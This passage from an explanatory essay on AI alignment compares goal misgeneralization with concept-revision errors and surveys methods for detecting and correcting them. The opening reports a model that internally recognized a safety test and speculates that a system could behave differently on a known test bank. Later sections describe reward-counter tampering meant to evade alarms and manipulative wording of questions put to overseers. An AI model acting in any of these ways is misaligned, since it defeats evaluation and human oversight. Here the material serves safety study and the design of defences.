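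Finally, a system may recognize that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studied this with a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input, into text. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer, Kyle, was going to retire it and was having an affair. It didn't blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the text from its activations described the situation as a constructed scenario. On a well-known set of programming problems, the text sometimes named the benchmark. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

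A fixed bank may be especially easy to recognize, since the same cases arrive together after every update. A system that recognized it could repeat its old verdicts there and apply its new concepts everywhere else. The Kyle test shows only that a model can represent a test as a test without writing that it is one. It doesn't show Claude changing its verdicts in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more realistic inputs reduced the signs of recognition, so overseers could mix the banked cases into ordinary work. Overseers should also keep the cases out of the training data so that the system can't memorize the verdicts.

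### Drift and changes of extension

If overseers can't rely on a system's behaviour, they can examine its activations with a probe, which is a simple classifier. To train one, researchers record the activations *h* for a set of labelled examples, then find weights *w* and a number *b* such that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for examples of the concept and negative for everything else. Overseers could run the same probe after every update, and a drop in its accuracy might suggest that the concept had changed.

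But a probe can fail even when the concept is the same. Imagine a network with two activations, the first of which is 1 for animals it counts as fish and −1 for all others. In representation drift, an update might move this information to the second activation, and later parts of the network would adjust to read it there. The old probe still reads the first activation, so it does no better than chance, though the network treats every animal as it did before. Now suppose the update changes the concept's extension instead, leaving the information in the first activation but changing the whale's value from 1 to −1. The old probe still matches the original labels for every other animal, so its accuracy over 1,000 species is 99.9%.

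In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, in all six pairs tested, because the model's activations drifted. The activations still contained the information, however. Dingeto restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, without labels, by fitting an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between the activations that the two versions of the model produced for the same inputs. A rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. The rest required a map that also stretched or skewed the activations in roughly 16 to 64 independent directions.

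An affine map applies one rule to every input, so if it repairs a probe, most of the encoding has probably moved together. A case that the repaired probe still classifies differently is a better candidate for a change of extension. But the map can also undo a real change of extension. If a layer has 4,096 activations, an affine map can usually match up to 4,097 pairs exactly, so fitting it to a few hundred cases could move the whale back to where it was. Overseers should therefore fit the map to other inputs and use the bank only to check the result.

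Sometimes a probe keeps working without repair. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, one fine-tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one fine-tuned to follow instructions. There were 450 prompts, and alarming words appeared in both the safe and the unsafe ones. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe because it is about stopping a computer program.

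In the successors, the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second. A rotation of 35° alone would preserve cos 35°, or about 82%, of the separation between the two groups along the probe's direction, which can be enough to tell them apart. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, and fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation looks more like general drift than a revised concept of harm.

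Dingeto and Tsatsos used different models, training and concepts, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show that overseers can't assume a probe will either keep working or fail after an update.

A stable AUC is also weak evidence about edge cases. The first set has 200 unsafe prompts, so if two of them went from scoring above every safe prompt to scoring below every one, the AUC would fall by only 0.01. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts in the second set that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to the appearance of harm. A probe like this could keep working even if the model's concept of harm had changed.

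### Movement without revision, and revision without movement

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measure how far concepts move during reinforcement learning. They represent each concept by a fixed set of labelled examples and average the directions of the examples' activations to get an axis. The distance between the old and new axes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. When they trained Qwen2-VL, a model that processes pictures and text, to answer questions about pictures, almost all the movement was in the final layer, where it reached about 0.026, an angle of about 13°. They also trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 maths problems for 750 steps and tracked 18 concepts, such as units of measurement. Most of these concepts hardly changed in most layers.

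These results suggest that reinforcement learning can leave most encodings nearly intact, but they are weak evidence about extensions. The researchers decided which examples belonged to each concept, and if the model stopped applying a concept to a few of them, the average direction might barely change. In Qwen2-VL, the region fitted to a concept's examples hardly separated them from other pictures. In a test with equal numbers of both, only about 51% of the pictures inside the region were examples of the concept. The language model improved only from 51.2% to 53.6% on new maths problems, so it may not have learned enough to revise many concepts.

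A system's behaviour can also change while its representations stay the same. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent forms. In their main experiment, each symbol had six forms, and they fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only three. The share of the other three forms in the networks' output quickly fell from one half to almost zero.

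To test the networks' representations, Luo and colleagues replaced an allowed form in a sequence with a deleted equivalent and measured the overlap between the activations for the two sequences. An overlap of 1 means the network represents them identically. The overlap stayed near 1 long after the networks had stopped producing the deleted forms, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training steps. This pattern appeared across four training runs, and a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

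During the long period when the overlap was near 1, a probe for the symbols might have detected nothing, although the networks' behaviour had changed. The later fall in overlap is closer to a change of extension, because the networks began to represent the deleted forms as if they belonged to different symbols. They also became worse at using those forms to predict what came next. The researchers attribute this to noise that accumulated over many updates, so the change in the category did not come from better understanding.

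This measure is better suited than a fixed probe to detecting concept revision, because it compares two cases within the same version of a network. If drift rotates both sets of activations together, the overlap stays about the same. An overseer could compare whale oil with cod oil before and after each update. If the machine used to represent them alike and no longer does, it has probably drawn a new boundary between them. The overseer would still have to check whether the machine's inspections depend on that boundary.

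Designers can also make chosen concepts easier to detect in a model's activations. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra objective that made 64 chosen words easier for simple classifiers, called probes, to detect. New probes then reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without the extra training, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting text. But designers have to choose the concepts in advance, and a revision may involve a concept they didn't choose.

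### Turning activations into text

A tool that describes activations in ordinary language could reveal a concept that nobody thought to probe for. Such tools may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives this trend as one reason for the company's growing interest in monitoring activations directly, and his *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A model like that might revise a concept, for example by reclassifying whales, without leaving a written trace.

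The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation *h* into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training makes *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation and E averages over many inputs. The fraction is 0 if the tool always reconstructs the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs each activation perfectly. Their tools reached 0.6–0.8.

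Text produced from a model's activations can help explain an unexpected change in behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The text from its activations mentioned Russian well before the model began to answer, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

An overseer who found changed verdicts about whale oil could use the tool to describe the machine's activations as it read "fish oil" in its orders, before and after the update. If the description changed from "sea creatures" to "cold-blooded animals with gills", the orders might now refer to the zoologists' concept. The overseer could then edit the new description back to "sea creatures", convert both versions into activations, and add the difference to the machine's activations. If the machine resumed inspecting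 whale oil, that would be good evidence for this explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a rhyme that Claude was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time.

The tool's main weakness is that it often gets details wrong. It is more reliable about themes, but whether "fish" includes whales is a detail. Dingeto tested a similar tool for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, and checking whether the reconstructed activation became worse. Only about 2% of the changes made it noticeably worse. This probably underestimates how many claims reflect the activation, because the test isn't very sensitive. Even so, "fish, including whales" and "fish, excluding whales" might produce almost equally good reconstructions.

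Comparing versions of a model is also difficult because drift could make a tool trained on the old version unreliable on the new one, as it did with Dingeto's probes. Overseers could train a new tool after each update, but the two tools might describe the same concept in different words.

The J++ lens avoids long descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present it as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*. It applies one linear map to each layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. If the factory machine left a red cube behind, the lens might show "palladium" as an intermediate step. That would reveal a concept involved in one decision, but the overseer would still need many other cases to learn what the concept covers.

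The table compares how these methods perform on the two failures.

| Detector | Goal misgeneralization | Concept-revision value error |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that separate the goal from proxies | Can find a wrong goal before deployment, if someone thought of the proxy | Can find one only if overseers repeat the tests after the update |
| Input-novelty detector | Flags many inputs that could expose a wrong goal, along with many harmless ones | Can stay silent, because the inputs may be familiar |
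| Disagreement among models trained on the same data | Flags inputs where the models' goals differ, but misses a proxy they all share | Can stay silent, because the models may not include the updated system |
| Bank of old cases | Misses errors that appear only on new kinds of input | Finds changed verdicts on banked cases, but a person must explain them |
| Fixed probe | Can show that a network represents the intended feature, but not that its goal uses it | Can fail because of drift alone, or keep working while edge cases change |
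| Overlap between pairs of cases | Can show whether a network distinguishes two cases, but not which one its goal favours | Can show a new boundary between cases, but not whether the goal depends on it |
| Turning activations into text | Can suggest which feature the system is following | Can suggest which new concept the goal refers to, but is unreliable about details |

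## Preventing and correcting each failure

Designers can prevent some goal misgeneralization by training on situations where the intended goal and its proxies require different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels largely prevented the failure. In a bigger environment, designers may not know which situations these are, and if they are rare, ordinary training does little to correct how a system behaves in them.

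### Searching for situations that expose a proxy

Suppose a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages 0.99 points. Standard training maximizes the average score, and correcting this mouse would raise that average by only 0.01.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues judge a policy π by its regret, which is how far its expected reward *V* in a maze θ falls short of the best possible:

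*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. Minimax-regret training aims for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. This mouse's worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible, however rare the mazes with cheese outside the corner are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the minimum, its reward on any mixture of the same mazes is within ε of the best possible.

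In practice, a second program, the adversary, estimates the agent's regret in each maze and keeps returning the agent to the mazes with the highest regret. An adversary called PLR can only replay mazes that have already appeared in training, while one called ACCEL also makes small random edits to them. The researchers tried both in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the levels that separated the goals.

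Standard training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world, distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the corner world, every version of minimax-regret training tested succeeded with 1% of such levels. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret values, was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

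Those exact values came from a program that solved each level, which wouldn't be possible for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate the best possible reward in a level from the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. In the key world, ACCEL did worse with these estimates than standard training did. Chests are scarce in the levels that separate the goals, so the agent rarely scored well there by luck, and the adversary underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

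PLR also can't help if no training level separates the goals, because it has no such level to replay. ACCEL prevented the failure even then, but only when its edits could create separating levels. All the versions relied on a correct reward in those levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to supply for unusual cases.

An older method used a language model to look for the proxy. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused an agent's training in a cheese maze and asked GPT-4 Turbo what might go wrong. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. GPT-4 then compared pairs of the agent's paths through more varied mazes, and they used its preferences as a new reward for the rest of training, which took place in the original mazes. They tested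 ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent improved for seven of them. It didn't improve for the smallest, where the goal and the proxy coincided.

### Concepts that don't exist yet

The minimax guarantee covers a fixed set of situations, scored by a fixed reward. A concept the system forms later can include distinctions that are missing from both the situations and the reward.

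Suppose the designers of a diamond-making machine happen to include carbon-14 crystals in its training. If the machine can't detect neutrons, no amount of training will teach it to treat these crystals differently from other diamonds. If the people giving the rewards haven't heard of neutrons either, they can't reward the right choice. When an agent sees only part of its environment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound allows for regret that no single policy could avoid, such as the regret in this case. The designers could repeat the search once the machine can detect neutrons, but first they would have to decide whether carbon-14 crystals count as diamonds.

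More varied data is a remedy for goal misgeneralization but does little to prevent concept-revision value errors, for which designers have proposed other remedies.

### Goals about signals

Holtman proposes defining the goal only in terms of sensor readings and commands to actuators such as motors, which every later model must keep. A goal defined this way is vulnerable to tampering. An agent rewarded for the reading of a paperclip counter could alter the counter or write a large number directly into its processor's input.

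The agent can consider those plans only if its world model is accurate enough to represent the counter and the processor. This design is supposed to make it safe for the agent to understand the world better, but that better understanding also makes tampering possible.

The first of several defences Holtman suggests is to cap the reward, say at 5,000 paperclips per step. Without a cap, a plan with a 1% chance of producing an astronomically large number beats any honest plan. With the cap, that plan is worth about 50 per step, far less than an honest output of 4,000. But a cap isn't always enough, because a plan with a 99% chance of success would still be worth 4,950.

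The second defence is to put alarms around the counter and the processor and subtract a large penalty if one goes off. If tampering could earn at most *B* under the cap and the penalty is 200*B*, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms has an expected penalty of 2*B*, which is more than it could gain.

A clever agent might find a way past the alarms that the alarms' designers overlooked. Holtman therefore adds a decoy, a button inside its own alarmed zone that gives more reward than any other form of tampering. An agent that learns to fool the alarms should press this button first, which shuts the agent down. These defences still depend on accurate predictions by the agent. An agent that wrongly expects a plan to be harmless could damage its own processor by accident.

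None of this corrects a signal that was a poor proxy from the start, such as a magnetic counter in a factory that switches to plastic clips.

### Keeping the old concepts for evaluation

Designers could instead use the new model to make predictions and keep the old concepts for judging them. The fish-oil machine could use its zoology to predict which ships will carry whale oil, and its old classifier to decide which barrels to inspect. This requires a way to translate the new model's predictions into the old terms, such as de Blanc's map between ontologies.

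If designers freeze only the part of a neural network that assigns reward, representation drift in the rest of the network can still change what that part's input means. The designers would also have to keep the old encoder and give it predicted observations that it can still process.

Even if the translation works, the old concepts may be wrong. If the machine that sorts rubes learned "red things" when its owners meant red cubes, freezing its concepts guarantees that it will keep selecting red eggs. Other concepts become wrong later. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police AI that learned an old definition of death, in which a person dies when their heart stops. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing several deaths.

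A better predictive model can also make a flawed evaluator more dangerous, as Ngo and colleagues argue. Suppose a frozen classifier gives its highest score to one bad plan in every 1,000. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. If it compares 10,000, it will almost certainly find one, and it will choose that plan if no good plan scores as high. Accurate predictions make this worse because the planner can identify which plans will lead to the outcome that the classifier overrates.

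So freezing the evaluator while the predictor improves is safest when the evaluator was right to begin with and the planner doesn't search very hard, but designers can't count on either condition in a powerful system.

### Asking people

A system that notices two possible meanings of its goal can stop and ask which one people want. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that an AI do this when its measure of how far the candidate rewards diverge passes a threshold. In the example of clicks and smiles, a threshold of 0.05 would have made the AI stop and ask before it tried nagging or endless jokes. The paper recommends asking about the cases that best separate candidate rewards that fit the training data well but are hard to satisfy together.

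Asking for clarification could help with both failures. The factory machine could ask about the first red egg, and after learning about metals, it could ask about red cubes containing vanadium. But it has to recognize that a case is unclear, and it won't recognize this about a red egg if it has only ever considered colour.

The AI also has to know which differences people care about. A surgical robot might find a way to rebuild a sick dog as its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve, because its body couldn't use the molecules in ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. The robot couldn't work out from the geometry alone that it should ask people about the dog but not the diamond. If it asked about every unusual change, it would ask constantly, but to ask only about the important ones,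 it would already need to know a good deal about what people value.

The wording of a question can determine the answer. The fish-oil machine could ask "Should I inspect oil from mammals?" or "Should I go on inspecting the oils I have always inspected?" Both questions are honest, but a busy official might say no to the first and yes to the second. If the machine can predict these answers, then when it picks the wording it is in effect choosing its own orders and getting the official to approve them.

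*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests giving the AI examples of manipulative and honest questions, so that it learns to prefer honest ones. A reader suggested that the part of the AI that chooses questions shouldn't share the desires of the part that makes other decisions. But the post concludes that a sufficiently powerful AI could eventually get whichever answer it liked by asking only questions that passed as honest. People would then have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to rely on its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

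### Who counts as the people to ask

The system may also revise its concept of whom to ask. Suppose the factory machine has orders to bring any doubts to "the owners", and it has always taken them to the managers who answer at a particular terminal. It then learns that, under company law, the owners are the shareholders. The managers want all the red cubes, while the shareholders want only those containing palladium. The machine can't settle the matter by asking the owners, because it doesn't know which group "the owners" refers to.

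The diamond maximizer could have the same problem with its concept of a programmer. If it defines a programmer as a person made of indivisible atoms, then after learning about quarks it will find no programmers to ask.

The designers could tie the questions to a physical terminal instead of to a concept of the owners. Learning company law would not change that goal, but it would again be a goal about signals, and whoever controlled the terminal would control the machine. The designers could also have the machine ask before it adopts a revised concept of its overseers, while the old concept still identifies someone, and require both the old and the new group to agree before it changes whom it obeys. This would at least reveal the disagreement between the managers and the shareholders, but only if the machine noticed that it was revising the concept.

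### Repeating value training

Overseers could also repeat the system's value training after every major update, even if no one has found an error. Franklin and colleagues go further and say that retraining on new data during deployment is essential, because concepts such as death keep changing.

The result depends on which cases the training includes. The factory machine that learned about metals and started to select palladium made 20 errors on the old batch, by leaving behind red cubes that contained vanadium, and 16 on the new batch. If the owners want all the red cubes, they could retrain it on the old batch until it makes no errors there. It might then learn to select cubes, which would be correct on both batches. But every red object in the old batch is a cube, so it might just as easily go back to selecting red things. It would then make 100 errors on the new batch, and the retraining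 would have replaced a concept-revision value error with goal misgeneralization.

Retraining may also leave much of the revised goal in place. In Brown and Young's mazes, early goals persisted through later training and could interfere with learning new ones. Of the 500 red cubes in the old batch, 480 contain palladium, so a machine that values palladium already gets nearly all the reward available in retraining, and only the other 20 cubes create pressure to change its goal.

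Brown and Young also found that when two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences significantly. Value training after an update may therefore not have the effect it would have had before. But their agents learned new goals rather than better world models, so the result is only a rough guide to what would happen here.

Retraining can itself alter other concepts, so overseers would need to rerun their bank of old cases afterwards, as they would after any other update.

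### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's proposed remedy for both failures is concept extrapolation, which Franklin and colleagues define as taking a concept learned in one setting and extending it safely to a more general one. They apply it to both goal misgeneralization and the breakdown of old concepts. In the tested versions, the system learns from labelled examples, then collects unlabelled examples from the new setting. It looks for several meanings that all fit the old labels but disagree about the new examples. It then either asks a person to choose between them or acts in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

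*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses a similar two-stage method for classifiers. One of its tests uses pictures of birds. In the training pictures, every land bird appears against land and every water bird against water, so the labels could refer to the bird or to the background. The method trains several classifiers that classify the unlabelled pictures differently, then needs only a little extra information to choose the right one.

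Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked on concept extrapolation, built a harder test called HappyFaces from the example of faces captioned "happy" or "sad". Captions and expressions always match in the labelled pictures, but some of the unlabelled pictures are mismatched. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for captions, without being told which pictures are mismatched. An algorithm that behaves mostly at random can score 75%. The company's own method scored 92.5% when only a tenth of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. The method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* works best when about half of them are mismatched.

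A critic of the benchmark pointed out that it resembles the familiar task of sorting unlabelled data into groups, and that a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. Two were enough here because the designers built in exactly two meanings.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. They first trained the agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then had it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward. Their algorithm used the images to propose two possible rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. The agent then trained with the chosen reward for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins.

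They tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row is a useful comparison because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent beat that accidental rate by less than 4 percentage points, and the agent with the chosen reward beat it by about 16. The agent with the chosen reward also turned back for coins it had passed. But it missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and unlike the standard agent, it had practised in levels of the new kind. Its algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to examine.

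Both tests are about goal misgeneralization, because neither gave a system a better understanding of familiar inputs. The method might extend to concept revision if it searched for new candidates after every update, but it would need examples on which the candidates disagreed. The old data might contain no such examples for a machine that has just learned about neutrons.

### Acting cautiously

When nobody is available to choose between candidate meanings, the system has to act under several at once. Armstrong and colleagues' cautious agent maximized the average of its two rewards, which worked reasonably well in CoinRun because the agent could often both get the coin and reach the end. But maximizing an average can sacrifice one candidate entirely. Suppose a diamond-making machine has two candidate meanings of "diamond", one that includes carbon-14 and one that doesn't, and can make either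 100 crystals of carbon-14 or 45 of ordinary carbon. Making the carbon-14 crystals scores 100 under one meaning and 0 under the other, for an average of 50. Making the ordinary ones scores 45 under both, so the machine makes the carbon-14 crystals.

A machine that maximized the lower of the two scores would make the ordinary diamonds. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends a softened version of this rule, at least at first. The strict version fails if no plan can satisfy one of the candidate meanings. For example, if the candidates include "made of atoms that have no parts", every plan scores 0 under that meaning, so the lowest score is always 0 and the rule can't rank the plans. Someone also has to choose the candidates, and neither version of the rule offers protection if the right meaning is missing.

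In a plan from August 2026, Armstrong still presents a general solution as future work, listing solutions to the three components of value generalisation among the programme's intended outputs. Armstrong also warns that the same technology would make AI more capable, and that this effect can't be separated from the technology's benefits for alignment. Ngo and colleagues' argument implies that the added capability would be dangerous if the system extended its empirical concepts well but its values only partly correctly.

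### When nobody notices the error

Some of these remedies work only after an alarm, while others are already in place when the error occurs. Minimax-regret training doesn't require anyone to know what the proxy is. A goal about signals stays attached to the same readings even if nobody knows that the system has revised its concepts, and Holtman's decoy button can stop an agent whose tampering no other alarm has detected. Scheduled retraining can also correct an unnoticed error if the training cases expose it. Pausing to ask people can't help if neither the system nor its overseers detect any ambiguity, and freezing concepts preserves any error they already contain.

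| Remedy | Goal misgeneralization | Concept-revision value error | If nobody notices the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret training | Can correct the goal during training, if separating situations are available and correctly rewarded | Can't cover distinctions the system will learn later, unless designers repeat it | Still works against proxies that nobody has identified |
| Goal defined over signals | Leaves a badly chosen signal in place | Keeps the goal attached to the same readings, but a better model may reveal ways to tamper with them | Keeps working, though tampering may also go unseen |
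| Old concepts kept for evaluation | Preserves the wrong goal, and better predictions can make it more harmful | Prevents the change if the translation works and the old concept was right | Keeps working against new revisions, but preserves old errors |
| Asking people | Can settle what the goal means in a new situation | Can settle which new concept people want, unless the system has revised who counts as the people to ask | Fails, because nobody asks |
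| Repeating value training | Helps only if the cases separate the goal from its proxies | Can restore the intended behaviour on the training cases, but may bring back an old proxy | Works on a fixed schedule, if the cases expose the error |
| Concept extrapolation | Improved results in CoinRun and on mismatched pictures | Untested | Caution can help if the right meaning is among the candidates |
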